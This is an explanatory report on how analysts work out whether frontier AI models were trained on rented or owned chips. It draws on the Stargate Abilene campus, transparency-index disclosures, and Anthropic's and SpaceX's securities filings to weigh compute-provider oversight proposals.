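# How analysts determine whether frontier AI models are trained on rented or owned computing capacity

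## What it takes to say where a model was trained

Frontier AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are among the most capable of their time. Training one can occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips for months. Some developers own these chips, and others rent them from companies such as Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft. Developers seldom say which building they used or who owned the chips in it, so analysts work out the answer from company statements, securities filings, permits, satellite images, chip sales estimates and databases of large sites. The answer matters for policy because some proposals for overseeing AI development would work through the companies that rent out chips.

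### Training runs, chips and data centers

A model consists of billions of numbers, which training adjusts step by step to improve the model's outputs. A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the leading models. "Compute" means either the amount of calculation a run takes or the capacity of chips to perform it.

AI chips do this arithmetic many operations at a time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, while Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. A frontier run is far too large for one chip, so engineers network thousands of them into a cluster that works on a single job in a data center. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of the biggest sites, counts neighboring buildings as one AI data center if they run AI hardware and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. As a rule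 of thumb, neighboring means within about 10 km. The buildings need not form one network, so a single data center can hold several clusters.

Analysts measure the size of these sites in IT power or H100-equivalents. IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. H100-equivalents are the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the peak performance of a site's chips. The largest site Epoch AI knows of by IT power is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, but the largest by H100-equivalents is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee.

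Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. Post-training then shapes the model into something useful, increasingly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scores well. Serving users, also called inference, comes afterwards and does not change the model. The same chips can do all of this work, so knowing that a data center is busy is not enough to tell which work it is doing. In July 2025, OpenAI announced in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* that it had begun both training and inference at its new site in Abilene, Texas.

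The stages can also happen far apart in time. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models through post-training alone. A model with that history may have been trained in two or more places.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, shows why it matters which training stage a statement covers. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) names Abilene as the place of training without distinguishing stages. A few days earlier, Kan, Nanos and Kruse had objected in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (2026) to similar statements by OpenAI and Nvidia about a cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips, presumably the Abilene one, saying that only the RL stage ran on it. They cite no document for this claim. But OpenAI must have pre-trained GPT-5.5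 somewhere, since its *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) states that the model is not a fine-tune of an earlier one. If Kan and colleagues are right, OpenAI's statement about Abilene is true of the RL stage but doesn't establish where pre-training took place.

### Who does what at a site

A data center can involve a landowner, a builder, a facility operator who keeps the power and cooling running, a chip owner, and a user whose work runs on the chips. One company can fill all of these roles, but at Abilene, the first site of the $500 billion Stargate program of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, almost every role is filled by a different company.

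Lancium owns the land at Stargate Abilene, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*. Robb (2025), who interviewed Lancium's chief executive for *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, reports that the company only finds the land and supplies the power infrastructure. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, constructs the buildings through a joint venture. Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two* lists the venture's members as Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the investment fund Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years and rent the chips inside to OpenAI, according to a report in The Information quoted by the technology writer Siegler. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the chip owner and OpenAI as the user. It is less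 clear who operates the facility, but Epoch AI notes that Oracle does not, which makes Crusoe the most likely candidate.

Press reports and directories do not always distinguish these roles. TechSpot's *Oracle orders 400,000 Nvidia chips to power massive Stargate* names OpenAI, not Oracle, as the signer of the 15-year lease. Robb calls Lancium the developer, while The Information's report, as Siegler quotes it, uses that word for Crusoe. The *OpenAI* entry in Baxtel, a commercial directory of data centers, describes the site as leased from Lancium, and a line later describes Crusoe as leasing the buildings to Oracle. Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Stargate Campus* lists three names for the campus: Stargate Site 1, Lancium Clean Campus and Crusoe Abilene Campus. An analyst who merges databases without noticing this could count one campus three times.

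The word "our" isn't reliable evidence of ownership either. OpenAI refers to "our flagship Stargate site", and an Oracle press statement from November 2026 refers to "our Abilene campus". Neither company owns the land or appears among the partners in the joint venture behind the buildings.

A company's role at one site also doesn't carry over to the next. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped a plan to expand at Abilene and that Microsoft then took the adjacent 900-megawatt site with Crusoe as its partner, so Crusoe now has two customers side by side. Within Stargate, the 2025 announcements list SoftBank as the owner of the hardware at two sites and Oracle as the owner at the other five, all of it for OpenAI's use.

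### Rented capacity, owned capacity and the dedicated lease

Here, whether a developer rents or owns depends on who owns the chips, not who owns the land or building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that servers and networking account for about $26 billion of the roughly $38 billion cost of a gigawatt of IT power. A company that rents out chips also meters and bills their use, so it has the usage data that regulators would want.

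Owned capacity means chips that their owner uses. xAI, now SpaceXAI, bought a warehouse in Memphis in March 2025 and turned it into Colossus 2, as SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* describes. When the company trains its own models there, it uses owned capacity.

Rented capacity means chips that one company owns and another uses under contract. The renter may use only a small part of a site. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 at a Microsoft campus in Iowa. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* estimates that OpenAI used two data halls in one building, with a cluster of about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

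Abilene is a dedicated lease, meaning a long contract for all or most of a site whose chips another company owns. Oracle's contract gives one user the whole campus for years, under a program name that the public associates with that user. This is still rented capacity, but it can look like ownership from outside, and a careless analyst will classify it as owned. The same confusion can arise with the New Carlisle site, which Epoch AI lists under the names of both Anthropic and Amazon, with Amazon as the owner.

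### The steps of an attribution

An analyst has to establish six things to place a particular training run in a particular data center. Abilene is unusual in having public evidence for all six.

1. **A site exists.** Epoch AI dates the first land clearing at Abilene to the end of May 2024.
2. **It has a certain capacity.** Power and cooling equipment limit how many chips a site can run; Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene in November 2026 was 824 megawatts of IT power.
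3. **It holds certain chips.** OpenAI announced that the first Nvidia GB200 racks arrived in June 2025. That September, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025), journalists walked through halls packed with Nvidia GPUs.
4. **Someone owns the chips.** At Abilene, this is Oracle.
5. **Someone uses them.** This is OpenAI.
6. **A particular run took place there.** OpenAI has said so of GPT-5.5, and Oracle of a newer model it calls Astra-6.

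The later steps in the list are harder. Buildings, chillers and substations are visible from above, and permits often name a facility's owner. But Epoch AI says that even after a perfect analysis of a data center, it sometimes does not know who uses it or how much of it they use, because the deals between AI companies and cloud companies are often secret. Completing the first five steps does not establish the sixth, because a site with enough chips and the right user could have spent the training period serving ChatGPT instead of training the model.

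Site-level attribution identifies the data center where a model was trained. Provider-level attribution identifies only the company that supplied the compute, so it can skip the first three steps. If a developer announces that it trained a model on Oracle's cloud, an analyst can conclude that the capacity was rented without an address, a power estimate or a chip count. But the analyst still has to link the supplier to the training run. OpenAI's July 2025 announcement named Oracle, SoftBank, CoreWeave and Microsoft as Stargate partners, so showing that OpenAI was a customer of one of them does not show which one supplied the compute for a given model.

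The brand of chip may not reveal who owns it either. When GPT-5.5 came out, Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had trained it on Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia sells to nearly everyone, so the chips' owner was unclear until OpenAI named the site and Oracle's cloud six days later.

If a developer splits one training run between campuses, analysts may be able to name a single provider but not a single site, because one company may still own all the chips. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* predicted that Google would be able to split runs this way at gigawatt scale in 2025.

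### Observed, stated, inferred

The evidence for any step has one of three grades: *observed* if an outsider measured or documented it, *stated* if a party to the arrangement asserted it, and *inferred* if someone deduced it from other facts. Epoch AI's dated log of construction at Abilene contains evidence of all three grades.

Imagery from June 2025 shows chillers beside Building 1, an observation that anyone who buys the imagery can check. The evidence that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer by September 2026 is a statement by an Oracle executive on an earnings call. Oracle is in a position to know, but it also has an incentive to impress investors, and "delivered" is imprecise. Epoch AI assumes it means that the chips were in place and ready to use.

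The opening dates of the last two buildings are inferred. Epoch AI's analysts noticed that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September. They took Building 3 to have opened in April, seven months after the September image, so they added seven months to March and estimated early November for Building 8. The reasoning is sensible but weakly supported. Elsewhere, the same log gives late May for Building 3's opening, which would move Building 8's to late November, and on November 23 Oracle still described the campus as "nearly complete".

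An earlier inference about the same site was wrong. In mid-April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were running. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, enough for about two buildings, and the log now lists the other two as opening in May. The estimate was off by only weeks, and Epoch AI corrected it openly. But the error was revealed by a statement from Oracle, which owns the chips, and might have gone uncorrected at a site where the chip owner published nothing.

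Many published figures combine observation with inference. SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 in August 2025, inferred about 200 megawatts of cooling, and used that to estimate about 110,000 chips. Only the chillers were observed. The chip figure is an estimate of how many chips such a site could power, but readers who see it without the derivation may well mistake it for a count.

### The concentration claim

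Much writing on AI policy assumes the concentration claim, which is that frontier training takes place mostly on capacity rented from a few compute providers (companies that make computing capacity available to others). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar claim. It places the most advanced AI research "at or with" the largest data center companies, wording that also covers owned capacity.

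The claim matters because of proposals for a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which would require compute providers to establish who their customers are, as banks have long had to do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government apply such a rule to companies that rent out AI chips. Above a set amount of computation, which a provider can calculate from the chip-hours it already bills, the provider would verify the customer, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. It could also cut off a customer's access, which a seller cannot do once a buyer has the chips. But when a developer trains on chips it owns, there is no second company to do the checking. Egan and Heim suggest that large companies could keep the same records on their internal use, and Heim and colleagues insist that a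 developer should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. A developer that keeps records on itself is still self-reporting, however, and the unreliability of self-reporting is one of the reasons Heim and colleagues give for turning to compute providers. The word "few" in the claim also matters, because a rule that covers five or six large companies is much easier to enforce than one that covers every firm with a large stock of GPUs.

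## What developers disclose in model cards and announcements

A developer knows which chips it trained a model on, so its own publications are the obvious place to start. Most releases come with a model card, a short document describing the model's abilities, testing and intended use. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards, and some developers also publish a longer technical report. Companies announce supply deals and new data centers separately. These sources all provide stated evidence, but most of it is thin. Leading developers often disclose little about their hardware beyond who owns it, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose even the owner for their flagship 2025 models.

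### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest survey of these disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of mostly university researchers has published since 2023. (Foundation models are large, general models that can serve as the basis for many products, and they include all frontier models.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each applied to the company's flagship model. Nine indicators concern compute: the amount of calculation in the final training run, the amount in the whole project, the duration, the type and number of chips, the compute provider, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company divided its compute among teams.

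Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the researchers searched company websites, model cards, papers and regulatory documents, and an AI agent ran a parallel search. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then had a week to respond. This procedure establishes whether a disclosure exists and is specific enough to earn a point, but not whether it is true.

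According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of that fall comes from stricter questions, as only 9 of the 100 indicators carried over unchanged. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Microsoft, which builds models and supplies compute to other developers, declined to take part.

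The compute provider indicator is the only one of the nine indicators that more than half of the companies satisfied. The correct figure is 9 of 13, though Wan and colleagues give it as 9 of 13 in one passage and 9 of 14 in another. The 14 may be left over from the previous edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), which scored 14 developers. The company scores also confirm the count of nine, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney earned no compute points, leaving nine companies that could have satisfied the indicator.

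Seven of the nine companies that answered use their own clusters: Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta and xAI. The other two, AI21 Labs and Writer, are much smaller and between them rent from Amazon, Google and Lambda Labs. Counting only these answers would make large developers appear to train almost entirely on owned capacity, because the four companies that did not answer include OpenAI, which rents the chips at Abilene from Oracle, and Anthropic, which uses chips that Amazon owns at New Carlisle. The sample is therefore skewed, and the seven-to-two split is poor evidence for or against the concentration claim.

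### What a point for the compute provider reveals

The indicator, which replaced one called "Hardware owner" in the 2024 edition, comes close to covering whether capacity is rented or owned. Under the 2025 rules, the provider can be the developer, a cloud company or a national supercomputer. A developer with several suppliers earns the point if it makes a reasonable effort to describe how hardware ownership is divided among them. The researchers' sample answer is a single sentence naming Google's cloud.

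A company can satisfy the indicator while telling an analyst, at most, who provided the computing capacity. It doesn't have to separate pre-training from post-training or name the site, which none of the other 99 indicators requires either. A developer with a 15-year lease on a whole campus would earn the same point, with the same sentence, as one that rented a few hundred chips for a month.

Google's answers show that the score only loosely reflects what a developer discloses. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google says of its compute provider that its models are "trained and served by our own custom AI accelerators". The researchers awarded the point and recorded a self-owned cluster. They are very probably right about the cluster, since Google runs its own data centers. But the answer covers Google's models in general, not specifically Gemini 2.5, the model being assessed,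 and "our own custom" could as easily mean that Google designed the chips as that it owns them.

Google's answer to the preceding indicator, on hardware, earned no credit because it omitted the total number of chips, but it is far more useful. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips each, spread across multiple data centers. The pods processed different portions of the data in parallel and stayed synchronized. Since there were at least two pods, the run used at least 17,920 chips, and analysts cannot trace it to a single building. Google did not disclose how far apart the data centers are. They could be neighbors on one campus, which Epoch AI would count as a single site, or they could be in different states.

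The label "self-owned" doesn't distinguish between chips that a developer owns and chips that its parent company owns. DeepSeek, for example, belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. The distinction matters little for deciding whether the capacity came from an outside provider, but it could matter to a regulator who needs to know which company keeps the usage records.

### OpenAI's change from "Microsoft Azure" to no disclosure

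In the 2024 edition, OpenAI named "Microsoft Azure", Microsoft's cloud, as the owner of the hardware behind GPT-4. A year later, when the flagship model was o3, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the compute provider as "Not disclosed", along with chip type, chip count, duration and amount of computation. OpenAI wrote the report itself, so the information isn't missing because researchers failed to find it. Wan and colleagues cite the change as an example of a company becoming less open.

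OpenAI did not say why it left the answer blank. It may have considered the information commercially sensitive. A two-word answer may also no longer have been accurate, since OpenAI was adding suppliers at the time, as its list of Stargate partners shows. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o, a full answer would have had to cover an older pre-training run as well as the newer reinforcement learning. But complexity alone can't explain the blank, because the rules allow for several suppliers.

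OpenAI changed what it disclosed, but the public record doesn't show whether it trained o3 somewhere other than Azure.

OpenAI named Abilene as a training site for GPT-5.5, one of its later models, in a post about infrastructure. An analyst who read only the documentation for OpenAI's models might have missed it.

### Six developers compared

The table shows how six leading developers scored on the two most relevant indicators. A company earned the hardware point only if it disclosed both the type and the number of chips, so a company without the point may still have disclosed one of the two.

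| Developer and model | Chip owner | Type and number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | No point | No point |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Self-owned | Both given |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Self-owned | TPUv5p, total number missing |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Self-owned | Nvidia H100, chip-hours but no number |
| OpenAI, o3 | Not disclosed | Neither given |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Self-owned | No point |

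DeepSeek was the most forthcoming of the six, with four of the nine compute points, although analysts dispute whether its figures cover all its chips. xAI's only compute point was for disclosing the provider. Across the 13 companies, developers disclosed the least about compute for the models that probably used the most.

Meta's answers became less informative between the two editions. It reported 16,000 Nvidia A100s for Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it reported 7.38 million hours of H100 time, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran. Analysts can't calculate the number of chips from this figure without knowing how long training took. A cluster of 10,000 would need about a month to reach that total, and a cluster of 100,000 would need about three days. The figure also covers more than one Llama 4 model, so knowing how long one of them took to train wouldn't be enough.

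Meta's model card also reports location-based emissions of 1,999 tons for the training. This figure is calculated from the carbon intensity of the grid that supplied the power, so in principle it offers a clue to where the training took place. At 700 watts per chip, 7.38 million hours comes to about 5,170 megawatt-hours. The emissions therefore work out to roughly 0.39 tons per megawatt-hour, or slightly less after an allowance for cooling and other overhead. This is close to 0.375, the US data center average that appears in the Index's own sample answers, so Meta may have used a national average or trained somewhere with an ordinary American grid. A site with unusually clean or dirty power would have been easier to distinguish.

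Meta's wording also restricts the chip-hours to pre-training, so the figure doesn't show where Meta ran the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed. The self-owned label doesn't distinguish between stages either. A developer that pre-trained on its own chips and then rented capacity for post-training could accurately say it used a self-owned cluster for pre-training, and a hurried reader would take that to cover the whole model. This gap grows as post-training takes up a larger share of the work.

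Developers sometimes publish these documents late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Google took so long to publish the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it was keeping its public commitments. The details about pods and data centers come from that technical report, so analysts who studied Gemini 2.5 at its release did not have them.

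All six developers have since released newer models, and some of these also have the summary of training content that EU law requires. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, were both published in July. They describe training data in broad bands, such as "more than 10 trillion" tokens (word fragments) of text for Grok 4.5. One field, model dependencies, helps with attribution. Both companies entered "Not applicable" there, which suggests that neither model is a modified version of an earlier one. If so, each had its own pre-training run, and an analyst can't assume that the company reused a base model trained on an older cluster.

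### Wording that leaves the supplier open

Anthropic earned no compute points, but it has named suppliers. When it announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom in 2026, it said it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It also called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner".

These statements narrow the possibilities but don't show where any particular model was trained. "Claude" is a family of models, and Anthropic could have trained one on Trainium and another on TPUs. "Trains and runs" covers both training and inference, so the sentence would still be true if Anthropic used one of the three chip types only to serve customers. Anthropic adds that it matches workloads to the chips that suit them best, so it probably divides the work unevenly. The use of Trainium suggests that Amazon owns the chips, and the use of TPUs suggests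 that Google does, while the use of Nvidia's GPUs doesn't suggest any particular owner. Even the first two inferences are uncertain, because a company that designs chips can sell them as well as rent them out.

"Primary training partner" is the most informative of these phrases. It implies that Amazon supplies more of Anthropic's training compute than anyone else. But Anthropic doesn't disclose Amazon's share, and "partner" could include help with chip design or software. The phrase supports a guess that a given Claude model trained mostly on Amazon's chips, but a database entry listing Amazon as the provider would need a qualification.

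AI21 Labs, a small developer with several suppliers, disclosed enough to show that it rented all of its capacity and to identify two likely providers, but not how much each supplied. Wan and colleagues quote its statement that it trained its Jamba model on about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google. In its answer on environmental effects, AI21 refers to its compute providers and links to pages by Google and Amazon. The 600 or so Google processors were TPUs, almost certainly in Google's cloud. The other 900 or so were Nvidia chips, which could have been in either company's data centers.

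Developers also announce capacity they don't yet have. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* reports that Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom will supply about 3.5 gigawatts starting in 2027, and that a further deal with CoreWeave would add capacity later in 2026. These plans show whom Anthropic intends to rent or buy from, but not where it trained models that were already on sale when it signed the deals. Deal announcements tend to be large and memorable, so it is easy to mistake them for evidence about earlier training.

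Company-wide totals have a similar weakness. OpenAI disclosed the combined power capacity of its data centers, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. This helps analysts estimate how much compute OpenAI has, but the total combines inference, experiments and training, and OpenAI doesn't break it down by supplier or model.

### Why companies advertise and why they withhold

A compute provider gains from naming a famous customer. CoreWeave's shares rose more than 5% in premarket trading after its deal with Anthropic became public, according to Blockport. Being able to claim a leading model also helps a provider attract other customers. Providers therefore have reason to announce deals early and to describe a customer's use of their chips as impressively as they can. For example, a provider has little reason to specify that a model was only fine-tuned on its cloud, because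 "trained on our cloud" sounds better.

Developers benefit from appearing to have a lot of computing capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicized theirs, and Blockport describes a document arguing that spending more on infrastructure can lower costs and attract customers. A developer making that argument will emphasize its total capacity, including capacity that doesn't exist yet. It has less reason to explain that another company owns the chips, since the phrase "our data centers" impresses investors more.

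Developers' main incentive to withhold information is competition. Anthropic told the Index researchers that information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google told Stanford CRFM that it withholds the amount of computation because rivals could combine that number with a model's size, its architecture and a summary of its data to work out Google's methods. It added that the same details could help attackers.

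That argument is reasonable for the amount of computation, but much weaker for the name of the chip owner. Knowing that a model trained on Oracle's chips reveals almost nothing about how the developer designed it. Google discloses whose chips it uses while keeping the amount of computation secret. A developer that withholds its provider's name probably has other reasons, such as a confidential contract, negotiations with rival suppliers, or reluctance to reveal how much it depends on one supplier. These reasons are guesses, since none is documented for OpenAI or Anthropic.

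Contracts can also limit what a renter knows. Wan and colleagues learned from talks with companies that a developer on someone else's cloud may need the provider's help to report energy use or emissions, and they changed their rules to give credit to developers that explain such a gap. The established companies all own their clusters and have the meters, but they still disclosed less than the startups. Excluding the provider indicator, they satisfied 18.8% of the compute indicators on average, compared with 21.4% for the startups.

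IBM and Writer earned every point for compute disclosure, which shows that a frontier developer could also disclose this information in full. A frontier developer would give up more by doing so, however, because IBM's and Writer's models are cheap by frontier standards and neither company has a gigawatt campus to conceal from rivals. IBM puts the total cost of its model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run, and Writer puts the cost of its own at $7 million to $8 million.

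### Judging a company's statement

The most useful statements identify one model and one stage of training, describe a past run, and come from a company in a position to know. Google's description of its pods meets most of these criteria. It concerns Gemini 2.5 specifically and appears in a technical report, which mentions the hardware because it is needed to explain how engineers kept the pods working together. Google could have omitted details, but it had little to gain from falsely claiming to have used a second data center.

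OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.5 is more specific about where the training took place but less specific about which stage of training took place there, and Kan, Nanos and Kruse dispute it on the question of stage. The statement also appeared in a post promoting OpenAI's infrastructure. It is good evidence that some important part of the training took place at Abilene, but not that all of it did.

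Confirmation by the other party to a contract adds some evidence, but less than it seems to. Oracle and OpenAI both benefit if people think famous models were trained at Abilene, so their agreement on that point is weak corroboration. It would be stronger evidence if one of them confirmed something unflattering, such as that a building was late or that a run had used a competitor's cloud. Claims in securities filings also deserve more weight than those in blog posts, because misleading investors in a filing is more likely to bring penalties.

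The meaning of a missing disclosure depends largely on who looked for the information. A company that writes "Not disclosed" in its own report, as OpenAI did, is deliberately withholding the information, but outside researchers who find nothing may not have searched the right place. In the part of the Index that covers data, compute and other inputs, 59% of the indicators earned points only in reports that companies had written themselves, partly because those companies disclosed facts that weren't public before. xAI's missing hardware point is therefore weaker evidence of secrecy than OpenAI's, since Wan and colleagues compiled xAI's report from public sources. Anthropic's case falls in between, because the researchers wrote its report but the company reviewed it and still ended with no points for compute.

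## Securities filings, regulators' inquiries and mandatory reports

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe their business to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors can sue them if the description is false. Competition authorities can demand contracts and internal documents, and a few laws require developers to report on their largest models. All of this is still stated evidence, but companies have less choice over what to include than in a press release. It is good evidence of who pays whom for computing capacity, but much weaker evidence of how the buyer uses it.

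### What legal liability adds

Before its first public share sale, a company files a registration statement on Form S-1. SpaceX filed one in May 2026 and Anthropic in October. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the statement misstates a material fact or omits one that investors needed to avoid being misled, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care, so lawyers and bankers review the text before investors see it. Investors can also sue a listed company for fraud if it lies in a blog post, but they have to prove intent or recklessness.

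The covers of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) both warn that any representation "to the contrary" is a criminal offense, meaning any claim that the SEC has approved the shares or vouched for the prospectus, which it does not do. Anthropic's cover adds that the preliminary prospectus is incomplete and may change. Section 11 liability also begins only when the registration takes effect. A figure from an early version therefore deserves less weight than the same figure in the final one.

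Liability also leads companies to disclose facts they would not advertise. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own computing needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It also warned that these suppliers could learn about its business and compute requirements. That warning is somewhat relevant to know-your-customer proposals because it suggests that providers can see at least part of what a large customer is doing.

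Analysts can learn more about a deal by reading filings and announcements together. When Anthropic announced its first deal with SpaceX in May 2026, it named the data center and gave the power and the number of GPUs, but not the price, length or exit terms. SpaceX disclosed those terms in its S-1 two weeks later. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, traced the deal through both companies' records and found that each had disclosed details the other omitted.

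Securities law covers facts that matter to investors and has little to do with training itself. An investor will want to know what a contract costs and when it ends but may not care whether the chips were used for pre-training or for answering customers' questions. The timing of disclosure also depends on the share sale. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, dates that submission to June 1, almost five months before the public version.

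### Anthropic's purchase commitments

Anthropic's purchase commitments, which are promises to pay for future goods or services, came to at least $518 billion in a draft that Reuters saw in September, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese news report. The public filing of October 26 gave $542 billion to $567 billion, according to Forlini. By November 10, an amended version listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic may have signed new contracts in those weeks, but the totals also count different things, so the rise doesn't show that its capacity grew nearly as much.

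Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports the minimum payments that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. By contrast, Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found $213.8 billion in arrangements that either party could end or that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027. An analyst who counts the full $213.8 billion as capacity would include some data centers that may never be built.

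The minimum payments seem to support the concentration claim, since three companies would receive all $276 billion, but those payments are spread over many years and the ranking looks different over the next few months. Cape Fear Advisors' chart of the longer-term commitments, which cover Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others, shows $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may well pay the three cloud companies more than the minimum, but SpaceX could be one of its largest current suppliers despite being missing from the $276 billion.

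The draft also included contracts with other suppliers. Parekh lists up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, which specialize in renting out AI chips, and more than $160 billion for TPUs through the chip company Broadcom. A know-your-customer rule limited to the three biggest clouds would not cover any of these contracts or the one with SpaceX.

Cloud companies' filings report capital spending, meaning money spent on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment. These figures show that a company is buying on a large scale, but a single total for Google or Microsoft combines chips for its own models, chips for outside AI developers and servers for ordinary business customers. The total can also leave out chips the company leases.

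### Leases, services and who controls the chips

Under US accounting rules, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control of an identified asset for a period of time. The customer has control if it gets substantially all the economic benefit from using the asset and decides how and for what purpose to use it. If the supplier can in practice swap in other equipment and would gain by doing so, the contract has no identified asset and is a service. A contract for a share of a larger system's capacity is usually a service too, unless the share is physically distinct or amounts to nearly the whole system.

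Leases and service contracts look very different in a company's accounts, though the physical arrangements can be almost the same. A lease goes on the balance sheet when it starts, as an asset and a debt. The customer records a service as an expense while using it and discloses any fixed minimum in the notes as a commitment. If two developers each occupied a hall of 50,000 GPUs, one under a contract that specifies the racks and the other under a contract that promises equivalent capacity, only the first would clearly have a lease.

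SpaceX sells computing capacity to Anthropic under what it calls cloud services agreements. The term suggests renting part of a shared system, but Anthropic's announcement covered all of Colossus 1. SpaceX is also arranging to lease chips itself. According to secwatch.observer's automated summary of a SpaceX filing, *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026), an entity managed by the investment firm Apollo will supply GPUs and related equipment for SpaceX to install in data centers of its choosing from the first half of 2027.

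A finance lease resembles a purchase on credit. SpaceX will pay a twentieth of each batch's cost every quarter, plus a fixed rate, so after five years it will have paid for the chips in full. The Apollo entity will own them in the meantime, but nothing in the summary suggests that it will decide what runs on them. If SpaceX trains Grok on them, the capacity will technically be rented. If it rents them to Anthropic, the owner, operator and user will be three different parties. A rule requiring the chip owner to identify customers would then apply to a financing vehicle that probably has no usage records, so the duty would have to fall on SpaceX as the operator.

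Under a program called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as a plan for Anthropic to set up its own data centers, outside partners will find the land and power and manage the facilities, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them. The rent is $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. If the partners own the chips, Anthropic will be leasing dedicated capacity rather than owning it.

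### How Colossus became rented capacity

xAI built the first Colossus cluster in Memphis for its own Grok models, and SpaceX took it over when it absorbed xAI in February 2026. A database entry from 2025 that listed the cluster as owned capacity would have been right. In May 2026 Anthropic took all of it: more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The chips and the building stayed where they were, and satellite images would have shown little or no change.

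The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the cluster became available because SpaceX was shifting its training to the newer Colossus 2, and that SpaceX described the rental as a way to earn money from unused capacity. The contract soon extended to Colossus 2 and, according to SpaceX's June prospectus, covered about 325,000 GPUs across both sites. A passage of SpaceX's S-1 reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026) states that Grok 5 was "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". In mid-2026, Colossus 2 therefore held both owned capacity on which SpaceX was training a frontier model and capacity that it had agreed to rent to a competitor.

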